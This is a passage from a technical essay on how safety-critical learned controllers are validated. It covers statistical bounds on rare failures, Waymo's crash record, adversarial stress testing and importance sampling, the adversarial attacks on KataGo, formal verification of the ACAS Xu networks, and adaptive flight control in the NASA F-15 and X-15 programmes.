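Suppose that unanticipated faults of all kinds arrive once every 100,000 hours on average, and that the controller fails on half of them. A 10,000-hour test then has a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) of including none of these faults. Yet they cause an average of 5 failures per million hours, which is 5,000 times the target of one per billion. The 3/n bound is still correct in this case, because a clean test of that length only supports a claim of fewer than 300 failures per million hours. Lowering the bound to 5 per million would take 600,000 failure-free hours.

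A longer test may also reveal only a small share of the possible kinds of fault. The same total of one fault every 100,000 hours could come from 1,000 different kinds, each occurring once every 100 million hours. A million-hour test would reveal about ten of them. Engineers could then train the controller on those ten, but unless that training also helped with other faults, about 99% of the problem would remain.

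### Estimating how often something new will turn up

Recorded faults offer some evidence about kinds of fault that have not yet occurred. Suppose a fleet has logged 2,000 faults and disturbances. Some kinds, such as sensor dropouts, appear hundreds of times, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a chance of about 12 in 2,000, or 0.6%, that the next event will be of an unseen kind.

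Removing an event from the log leaves no others of its kind only if that kind appears once in the whole log, which is true of 12 of the 2,000 events, or 0.6%. The chance that a new event is of a kind not seen before is therefore about 0.6%. If the fleet logs an event every 50 hours, it should meet a new kind about once every 8,300 hours.

This is one of the few ways to estimate the frequency of unanticipated events without listing them, but it has serious limits. It estimates how often new kinds of event occur, but not how dangerous they are. The next new kind could be an odd reading from a cabin thermometer or the loss of all hydraulic pressure. To get a failure rate, engineers would also need to know how often the controller fails on new kinds of event, and the log provides little evidence of that because it contains so few of them.

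The estimate also assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones. A fleet that moves from Phoenix to a city with snow will meet new kinds of event faster than predicted from its Phoenix log. How engineers sort the events matters too. If they file every sensor problem under one heading, fewer kinds appear only once and the estimate falls, though the machines have not changed. And 12 is a small count that could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance, so the 0.6% is rough even when the other assumptions hold.

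### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have produced a very large operating record for machines whose core functions depend on learned software. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many miles of driving it would take to support a safety claim. At the time, Google's fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate was no higher than that of human drivers would take the 275 million miles given above, with no deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

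Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure the death rate to within 20%. Engineers would have to observe about 96 deaths, since the precision of a count improves only with its square root. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the requirement is much lower, and a few million miles without one would be enough. None of this was new in principle. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND work cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini.

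Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That nearly matches RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies to a fleet with no deaths and a constant failure rate. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over Waymo's mileage, too few to compare the cars' death rate reliably with that of human drivers. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare fatal crashes separately and counts them together with serious injuries.

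For more common crashes, the differences are large:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require, regardless of who was at fault. It estimates human crash rates from police records and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate because people don't report about 32% of these crashes to the police. The comparison can't adjust for the time of day, and the cities it covers get almost no snow. The cars can also ask a remote human for information in unusual situations, so the figures describe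 the cars with that help available.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Until regulators changed the rule in 2025, automated-driving companies had to report scrapes that a person would ignore, so the researchers used the crash descriptions to keep only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes across all the companies, about 22% qualified, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

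The results for individual cities varied more. IIHS found a crash rate 35% below that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but they show how much the measured benefit depends on what one counts. The human baseline also varies widely between cities. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

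Together, the two comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers on surface streets in these cities. Waymo's total includes more than 180 injury crashes, so chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large. The evidence is weaker for any particular version of the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message in the same mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) argues that each software update or change in the cars' surroundings could invalidate the earlier experience.

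Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware releases. It says that this is common practice in vehicle safety research, that splitting the data would make the statistics less informative, and that it assesses each release separately before putting it on the road. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring the programme's overall effect. But a new release that had driven 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash would support an upper bound of only 0.3 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.21. For the newest version, people therefore have to rely mostly on Waymo's pre-release assessment.

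### Events that strike many cars at once

All these crash statistics treat each mile as an independent trial. This is roughly right for ordinary crashes, because a driver who runs a red light in Phoenix has no effect on a car in Austin. But cars in one fleet share software. A faulty update, or a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights, could put hundreds of them in the same unfamiliar situation within minutes.

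For events like these, years in service matter more than miles driven. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about six years before the latest figures. Even if no dangerous fleet-wide failure had occurred in that time, the 3/n bound would show only that such failures happen less than once every two years on average. A fleet twice the size would cover twice the miles in a year but gain no more evidence about annual events. Each event could also affect twice as many cars.

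Waymo argues that its cars have hundreds of human lifetimes of experience, so they regularly encounter many difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a driver running a red light. The crash record supports this argument for situations that common, but much less for those the fleet has encountered once or never.

How much this gap matters depends on the standard the cars must meet. Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had 55 more serious-injury crashes over the same distance. A fleet-wide failure would have to cause about that many to cancel the benefit so far, so someone who asks only that the cars do better than human drivers can accept considerable uncertainty about rare events. Aviation's requirement is much stricter. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours of driving. Even a perfect record over that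 time could show only that the failure rate was below about 3 per 10 million hours, which is nearly 300 times the rate Littlewood gives for flight-critical software.

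## What a deliberate search for failures can find

Testers who can't wait thousands of years for a rare failure can try to cause one. They can train a second program to provoke failures in simulation, or make dangerous situations more common in testing and then correct the estimated failure rate to account for that. For small neural networks, they can also prove that certain wrong outputs never occur. These methods find failures far faster than random testing, but only among situations that a simulator or a specification can describe.

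### A second learner that causes failures

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for a controller's failures. The controller stays fixed, while a second program, the adversary, chooses disturbances such as gusts or the manoeuvres of other pilots. Almost any aircraft will crash if the disturbances are violent enough, so testers want the adversary to find failures that are reasonably likely.

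*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses a three-part score to steer an adversary towards probable failures. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability. If the run ends in a failure, the adversary receives a bonus. If not, it loses points according to how far the run was from a failure, measured, for example, by the smallest distance between two aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the highest-scoring run is the most probable one that ends in a failure.

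Suppose a simulated pilot makes one choice a second for ten seconds, flying normally with probability 0.9 and swerving with probability 0.1. A particular run with two swerves has a probability of 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or 0.0043, and the logarithms of its ten probabilities add up to −5.4. A particular run with three swerves has a probability of 0.00048 and a total of −7.6. If both end in a collision, the adversary learns to prefer the run with two swerves. But ten seconds of normal flying would score −1.1, so the adversary needs some other reward to make swerving worthwhile. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that an adversary with no measure of how close it came to a failure may learn to choose only likely actions and never find one.

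Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when their aircraft are about to collide. They counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Starting from 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the adversary found a near-collision in 18. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilots took to respond, so a pilot told to climb while above the other aircraft began climbing from below it.

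With three aircraft, the adversary found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, the system told all three pilots to climb at the same rate, because it coordinates aircraft in pairs and the messages conflicted. The developers already knew about this problem. Other failures required a pilot to accelerate towards another aircraft at the last moment, which Lee and colleagues consider even less likely than their model implied. Where the adversary found no near-collision, the researchers could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

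The same method can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS, and found 28. The reverse search found 39. Such searches help a regulator compare a new controller with the old one by showing where the new one does worse.

### Making dangerous events common and correcting for it

Adaptive stress testing produces examples of failures but doesn't measure how often they would occur. Testers can estimate that frequency with importance sampling, which means drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur naturally and giving each resulting failure a smaller weight. If P is the natural probability of a situation and q is its probability in the test, the weight is P/q.

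Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and a driverless car crashes on 5% of those trips and on no others. Its true crash rate is one in 200,000 trips. The table compares 10,000 ordinary simulated trips with 10,000 where half include a cut-in.

| | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cut-ins | 1 | 5,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0.05 | 250 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 |
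| Typical estimate of crashes per trip | 0 | 250 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000005 |

The estimate in the last column, one crash in 200,000 trips, is correct. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million trips to produce 250 crashes.

Real traffic is harder to reweight because a crash can depend on what several vehicles do over many seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained an adversary to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move. Nearly every moment of ordinary driving is harmless and gives the adversary nothing to learn from, so they removed those moments from its training data. In one highway simulation, they discarded more than 99% of the time steps.

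On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million 400-metre runs in ordinary traffic but 91,000 with the adversary, about 2,100 times fewer. On 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was about 940-fold. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million. They claim an overall speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

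In 234 million ordinary simulated runs, the car crashed about once every 6.3 million runs. With the adversary, it crashed about once every 310. After reweighting, the results with the adversary agreed with the ordinary ones within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the method recovers the simulator's crash rate, though not necessarily the rate on real roads.

Several of the same researchers have since tested a newer version of Autoware, the open-source driving software used in the track tests. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated that it crashes once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is well behind commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the figure is weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

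The test also exposed a bug that nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, the car replanned its path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions relative to each other, so a tester with a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the bug and the developers fixed it. The test also found that the software ignored red lights when predicting where other cars would go, but Autoware's manual already mentioned this problem.

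### A Go program with a simple weakness

KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query that copy to predict its replies. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones that the opponent could surround and capture, and KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The strategy worked even when KataGo ran ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

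The opponent's play was otherwise weak, and people can easily teach a novice to defend against the trick. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three attempts to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games, starting in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues themselves put another copy through nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn. They then trained new opponents against the repaired versions:

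| Version of KataGo | Opponent | Search steps per KataGo move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
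| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |

For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level Go program around a different type of neural network, and it also lost to ring attacks. The repairs did help. The developer's training stopped the original opponent from winning at all, and the version trained over nine rounds was harder to beat when it searched more. But each repair mainly protected against attacks the program had already encountered, and training the attacker that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computing used for the program it beat. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show whether today's KataGo is still vulnerable.

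KataGo shows that a system can play extremely well on average and still fail in a simple, repeatable way. It learned by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this exposed it to too little variety. A controller trained on too narrow a range of faults can have the same kind of weakness.

Weather and worn parts, however, aren't chosen to exploit a controller's weaknesses, so a controller with a blind spot like KataGo's might fly for years without a failure. How much the blind spot matters depends on how often the situation that exposes it occurs, which an average score doesn't reveal either. But Go was easier to simulate than flight, because its rules are complete and no legal position was missing from the simulator, and the repairs still failed.

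### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

An adversary that finds no failure may have searched badly. Formal verification can rule out a failure within stated limits. Its standard test case is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a very large table. To save memory, engineers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it.

Each network takes in five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It picks one of five answers, either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. According to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), each network has 300 neurons. It has roughly 13,000 adjustable numbers.

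A proof is possible because each neuron does something simple. It adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if not. Consider a tiny network that computes

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 for any x from 0 to 10. If x is below 1, the second term is zero, so y = x, which is below 1. If x is 1 or more, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, which testing inputs one at a time could never do.

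With 300 neurons, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The solver introduced in *Reluplex* (2017) avoids working through them all by temporarily letting a neuron's output be inconsistent with its input, correcting the inconsistencies as it goes, and splitting the problem into cases only when necessary.

The user specifies a range of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. For example, the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The solver either finds an input in that range that produces an unsafe output or proves that there is none. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* applied a different verification method to a published list of ten desired properties and found that some of the networks violated some of them. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reproduces a comparison in which a network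 has unsafe regions that the original table does not. The learning introduced these errors, and verification is well suited to finding errors of this kind.

These proofs cover the network's individual answers, not whole flights. The five inputs describe only one other aircraft, so the specification cannot represent the three-aircraft encounters in which ACAS X had trouble. And if a faulty sensor reports that an aircraft 500 metres away is 5 km away, the network may give the right answer for 5 km. The proof would still be correct, but the aircraft could collide.

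Lee and colleagues point out that exhaustive methods scale poorly to larger controllers, so engineers often verify a simplified model or only part of a system. Researchers have verified far larger image-recognition networks, but usually only against slight changes to one given picture. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, but it still cites ACAS Xu as evidence that the original technique could work on real networks.

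The specification would still be hard to write even with faster solvers. An engineer can define "an aircraft within 500 metres" as a range of numbers, but nobody can write down the pixel values of every picture that contains a pedestrian.

### Ingredients that nobody modelled

All these methods depend on a list of things that can vary. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the traffic simulator that Liu and colleagues later used, and describes it as a way of "uncovering unknown unsafe events". But each hazard caused by a road user has a triggering condition, a behaviour and a probability. A rear-end hazard, for instance, might become possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle moving at least 5 metres per second slower. So the unknown events the simulator can reveal are unforeseen combinations of these ingredients, like the one that stopped the car in the roundabout.

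*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), which sets out the method behind the Autoware test, cites research showing that more than 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Searching through combinations of ordinary conditions and behaviour may therefore find the causes of most crashes.

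A simulator's crash estimate misses crashes caused by anything the simulator leaves out. In the cut-in example, suppose that mattresses also fall off lorries on one trip in 100,000, and that the car crashes half the time when they do. The true crash rate is then one in 100,000 trips, twice the earlier figure. A simulator without mattresses would still give an estimate of one in 200,000, and running it longer would only make testers more confident in the wrong answer. When Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, they mean that the estimates match the simulated traffic on average. They modelled mainly road layout and moving vehicles, and left conditions such as weather for later work.

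Liu and colleagues gave the car the exact positions of surrounding vehicles instead of making it detect them, and their method assumes that the car itself works properly. Their test could find bad decisions in traffic, but it could not show how the car would drive with a failing sensor or weak brakes.

Testers can get around part of this problem by simulating effects instead of causes. They could have simulated two engines that stop responding to the throttle without knowing about ice in the Boeing 777's fuel system. A jammed rudder in a simulator can stand for a broken cable, a loose tool or a cause that nobody has thought of.

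But the probability of such an effect is hard to estimate. If each engine failed independently once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. An adversary that looks for likely failures would rank a double failure near the bottom. A shared cause such as ice can make it far more likely, but a tester who doesn't know about the cause has no good way to correct the estimate. Outsiders who choose the faults can add effects to the list, but they can't supply these probabilities either.

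### Simulators that generate new scenes

Some developers hope generative simulators will supply elements that standard simulators lack. These simulators, often called world models, are neural networks trained on large amounts of video. They generate what a car's cameras would see as it drives, and the scene changes in response to the car's actions. Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* that their model can produce rare weather and unpredictable pedestrians, which standard simulators struggle to recreate. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows generated scenes with tigers and horses on the road.

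This helps because a tester no longer has to build each animal and its movements by hand. But people still often choose what to generate. *M4World* (2026) adapted a model using a few real clips of a truck carrying trees, then gave it pictures and a written description of the truck. Training on the resulting clips made a vision system substantially better at detecting such trucks. This is useful for addressing a gap that someone has already identified.

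A model could also generate scenes at random, and some might contain things no tester would have requested. These scenes may not be realistic, because the model was trained on few examples of the events that matter most. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that emergencies such as collisions are underrepresented in real data, so its developers added crashes from conventional simulators and a video generator. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes using records of real crashes to guide the simulation instead. This should make the crashes more realistic, but it also ties them to kinds that have already happened.

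Sun and colleagues add that in generated video, vehicles behave less realistically and break physical laws more often as a simulation gets longer. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that steering a model towards danger may also produce scenes that could not happen. It adds that the field has no standard way to measure how realistic generated scenes are or how many rare events they cover. A tester may therefore find a crash without knowing whether it could occur on a road. The tester also cannot turn such crashes into a failure rate, because importance sampling needs the natural probability of each scene.

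Generative simulators are more useful for finding weaknesses than for showing that few remain, and they are most useful for testing conditions a camera can record. Road video contains little information about how a cracked actuator or a blocked fuel line changes a machine's response, so testers still depend on engineers' models of the machine for such faults.

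## Controllers that re-estimate the aircraft after damage

A controller does not need a simulation of every kind of damage if it can measure the effects of the damage. An adaptive controller predicts how the aircraft should respond to each command, compares that with the sensor readings, and changes its control rule when the two disagree. Such a controller treats a blocked fuel line and a broken pump alike if they have the same effect on thrust. Engineers began working on adaptive controllers in the early 1950s and have since flown them on a rocket plane, a fighter, a business jet and a drone. Adaptation improved control in some of those flights and made the aircraft harder to fly in others.

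### Finding out what the controls do

The earlier example with a fixed rule used the equation x(next) = 1.4x + bu, where x is the error, u is the controller's push and b is how strongly the push acts. No single fixed rule could handle both a normal control and a reversed one. An adaptive controller treats b as unknown. After each step it has the old error, the push and the new error, so it can solve for b:

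b = (x(next) − 1.4x) / u

It then chooses u = −1.4x/b, which should bring the error to zero.

Suppose that damage has left b at either +0.5 or −0.5, and that the machine breaks up if x ever goes beyond 1.5 in either direction. The error is now 1.0. If the controller does nothing, the error grows to 1.4 and then to 1.96, which is past the limit. If it makes a small test push, or probe, of u = −0.1, the error becomes 1.35 when b is +0.5 and 1.45 when b is −0.5. Both are within the limit, and the controller can tell from the new error which way the control now works. A push of −3.78 in the first case, or +4.06 in the second, then removes the error completely.

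The probe has to be large enough for its effect to show in the sensor readings. These two outcomes are only 0.1 apart, so a sensor that can be wrong by 0.05 either way might not distinguish them. Doubling the probe doubles the gap, but if the control is reversed, it also raises the error to the limit of 1.5.

If the error instead starts at x = 1.2, it grows to 1.68 at the next step without a push, so the controller has to act at once. If b is +0.5, only a push of −0.36 or below keeps the error within 1.5. If b is −0.5, the push must be +0.36 or above. No push satisfies both conditions, so no controller, human or machine, can guarantee survival. If the two values of b are equally likely, a guess succeeds half the time.

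Once the error exceeds 1.5/1.4, or about 1.07, the controller can only guess. If the error starts at 1.0 and the controller takes one step to detect the fault, the error reaches 1.4, which is past that limit. More computing power or better training would not help then. A separate sensor that showed which way the control surface had moved might help, because the controller would not have to learn b by experiment.

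### When the sensor is what broke

The method relies on the readings being right. Suppose the control is healthy, with b = 1, but the sensor has frozen at 1.0. The controller makes the same probe and then re-estimates b at every step:

| Step | True error | Sensor reading | Estimate of b | Next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none yet | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.0 | 1.14 | −1.23 |
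| 3 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.33 | −4.29 |
| 4 | −3.12 | | | |

Without a push, the error should have grown from 1.0 to 1.4. The sensor still shows 1.0, so the controller calculates that its tiny push removed 0.4 and estimates that the control is four times as strong as normal. At the next step it attributes the same 0.4 to a larger push, so it lowers its estimate of the control's strength. Each push is 3.5 times as large as the one before, and the fourth destroys the machine, even though its controls were working perfectly.

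A fixed rule with the correct b would also lose control of this machine, one step sooner, because no controller can steady an unstable machine from a frozen reading. But the adaptive controller has also replaced a correct model with a wrong one. Engineers can slow this runaway by averaging over many readings or limiting how far the estimate may move, but both precautions delay the response to real damage.

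### NASA's F-15 and the jammed stabilator

NASA's modified F-15 provided the best-documented test of adaptation on a piloted aircraft. The programme's first phase estimated the aircraft's aerodynamics in flight, much as the example estimates b. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) notes that the flight controls never made full use of those estimates in the air. The second phase, which began flying in 2006, used a neural network to correct the commands directly from the error, without estimating the aerodynamics.

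The network was tiny by current standards. It had seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw, and its correction was a sum of inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Burken and colleagues give the rule by which the weights changed. For a single input a with weight w, it is

rate of change of w = −G(Za + L|Z|w)

Z is a learning signal calculated from the tracking error, and G sets the speed of learning. While an error persists, the first term keeps changing the weight of each active input. The second term pulls the weight back towards zero, more strongly when the weight or the error is large. The inputs included sensor readings, to deal with changed aerodynamics, and control commands, to deal with jammed surfaces. The engineers set the network's dead zones, the thresholds below which it stopped learning, at 120% of the errors they saw in a healthy aircraft.

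The network helped when the engineers made the aircraft less stable by altering how its canards, the small wings near the nose, responded. One pilot found the aircraft "much more predictable with the neural networks on." The jammed stabilator was harder. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report that a pull on the stick now produced more roll than pitch. Two test pilots flew close formation with another aircraft while the flight computer held the left stabilator at its normal trimmed position, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. They rated the difficulty on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 to 10, with lower numbers for an aircraft that is easier to fly:

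| Jam position | Pilot | Rating without adaptation | Rating with the first network |
|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, and 3 on a later date | 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A liked the adaptation and said the aircraft felt less sluggish. In that pilot's flight with the stabilator jammed 2 degrees away, the network cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. With Pilot B, the aircraft rocked from side to side in two of three flights. This was a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make the rocking worse. The three jams should have felt nearly identical once the aircraft was back in trim, and the network had learned different weights on different flights,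 so Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suspected that the adaptation had caused the differences.

They then put the recorded weights into a computer model of the aircraft. In one of the bad flights, a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch controls had grown and spoiled the roll response. A larger value of another weight, in the roll network, would have fixed this, but that weight hardly changed during the formation task. Its errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating, so the threshold, which had been chosen to protect a healthy aircraft, blocked the learning needed after damage.

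### How a bounded error can still oscillate

The proof behind the F-15's network shows only that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded, meaning they never exceed some finite size. A roll error that swings between −10 and +10 degrees per second forever is bounded, but it would alarm a pilot in close formation. Such proofs also usually assume that the pilot's commands don't depend on how the aircraft responds, whereas a real pilot reacts to the oscillation.

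Burken and colleagues traced much of the trouble to a delay. Signals between the network and the flight computer arrived four or five computing cycles late, or 0.05 to 0.06 seconds. The worked example shows why even a short delay matters. Let k be b multiplied by the gain, the number in the control rule. Without a delay, the error shrinks for any k between 0.4 and 2.4. If the push responds to the previous reading instead of the current one, the equation becomes

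x(next) = 1.4x − k × x(previous)

and the error dies away only if k lies between 0.4 and 1.0. A gain of 1.4 used to remove the error of a healthy machine in one step. With the delay, an error that reads 1.0 twice in a row goes on to 0, −1.4, −1.96, −0.78, 1.65 and 3.40. The swings keep growing, and a learning rule that raises the gain can push a stable machine into this condition.

The F-15's network tended to do that because one of its inputs, a, was the output of the ordinary feedback controller. Both a and the learning signal Z came from the same tracking error, so they usually had the same sign. Their product Za was therefore hardly ever negative, and the weight kept moving in one direction. A pilot's command produced an error because of the delay, the error increased the weight, and the larger weight acted as a higher gain. The aircraft began to oscillate, which produced more error and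 made the weight grow faster. The oscillation could continue after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

For the redesign, the engineers removed that input. They replaced the separate dead zone for each input with one for each axis, so that all the weights on an axis learned together. They made the learning slow down during violent manoeuvres, let unneeded weights decay, and rebuilt the yaw network to respond to sideslip. They then flew the jammed stabilator again:

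| | No adaptation | First network | Redesigned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for holding formation | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Largest roll-rate error when banking from side to side | About 14 degrees per second | About the same or worse | 7 degrees per second |

The improvement in roll error is large, but the ratings are weaker evidence, as Burken and colleagues acknowledge. The average of 4 matches Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's three ratings of 5, 3 and 4 for a jam at trim, and the average of 5 matches a 3 from one pilot and a 7 from the other. Pilot A's rating without adaptation also improved from 5 to 3 with practice, and the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll, so practice may account for some of the later improvement.

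The redesign also succeeded on a fault that its builders knew well by then. They had watched the first network fail on a jammed stabilator, worked out why from the recordings, replayed recorded inputs through the new version, and tested it on the same jam. Most of the changes, such as removing the correlated input, were general and might well help with other faults. But the comparison doesn't show how the redesigned network would handle a fault its builders had not studied. The engineers had tuned even the first network in simulation for this type of failure, but they had not anticipated how it would respond in flight.

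NASA began a follow-on project in 2009 to develop adaptive controllers that were simpler and easier to verify.

### The X-15 crash

Adaptive control already had a bad reputation when the F-15 flew, largely because of an X-15 accident on 15 November 1967. The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 carried aloft and released. NASA had three of them, and the third had an adaptive system called the MH-96. The system raised its gain until it detected an oscillation starting, then lowered it, so that the plane would respond in much the same way in thin air as in thick. It did not use a neural network. Pilots generally rated the third plane's handling as good as or better than that of the other two.

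Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the plane's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had tested the experiment for high-altitude conditions because it did not count as flight-critical. Warning lights for the computer and instruments came on. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported them and then rocked the wings as planned, but too far, and the nose began to drift right. Adams also reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, but ground controllers kept saying that the flight looked good.

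Near the top of the climb, at about 261,000 feet, Adams switched to direct control of the small thrusters that steer the plane where the air is too thin for its control surfaces. The main attitude display had two modes, and Adams's inputs suggest he mistook one for the other. The plane entered a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin after three turns, but the plane was then in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and 17 seconds after that the plane started to break up.

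*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only aerospace accident that killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Many engineers blamed the adaptation, and according to Burken and colleagues, research on adaptive control declined because of the crash. Later NASA reviews attributed the crash to a much wider set of causes. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the untested experiment set off the accident, and that Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. They also think that switching off the MH-96 when changing to manual control would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

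In 2017 Orr and Dennehy traced that oscillation to a latent design error in the system's fixed filters, which process signals inside the control loop and did not adapt. This considerably weakens the case against adaptation but doesn't rule it out as a contributor. Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain among the contributing factors, and its adaptive part set the gain.

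Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, a group from MIT and Boeing, had reached a different explanation in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They simulated the plane and the MH-96 in detail, representing the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right wing's control surface. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, paused there near its peak altitude, then dived and spun, as the real one had. On this account, the MH-96 failed because its adjustments could not compensate for such a large change in the controls.

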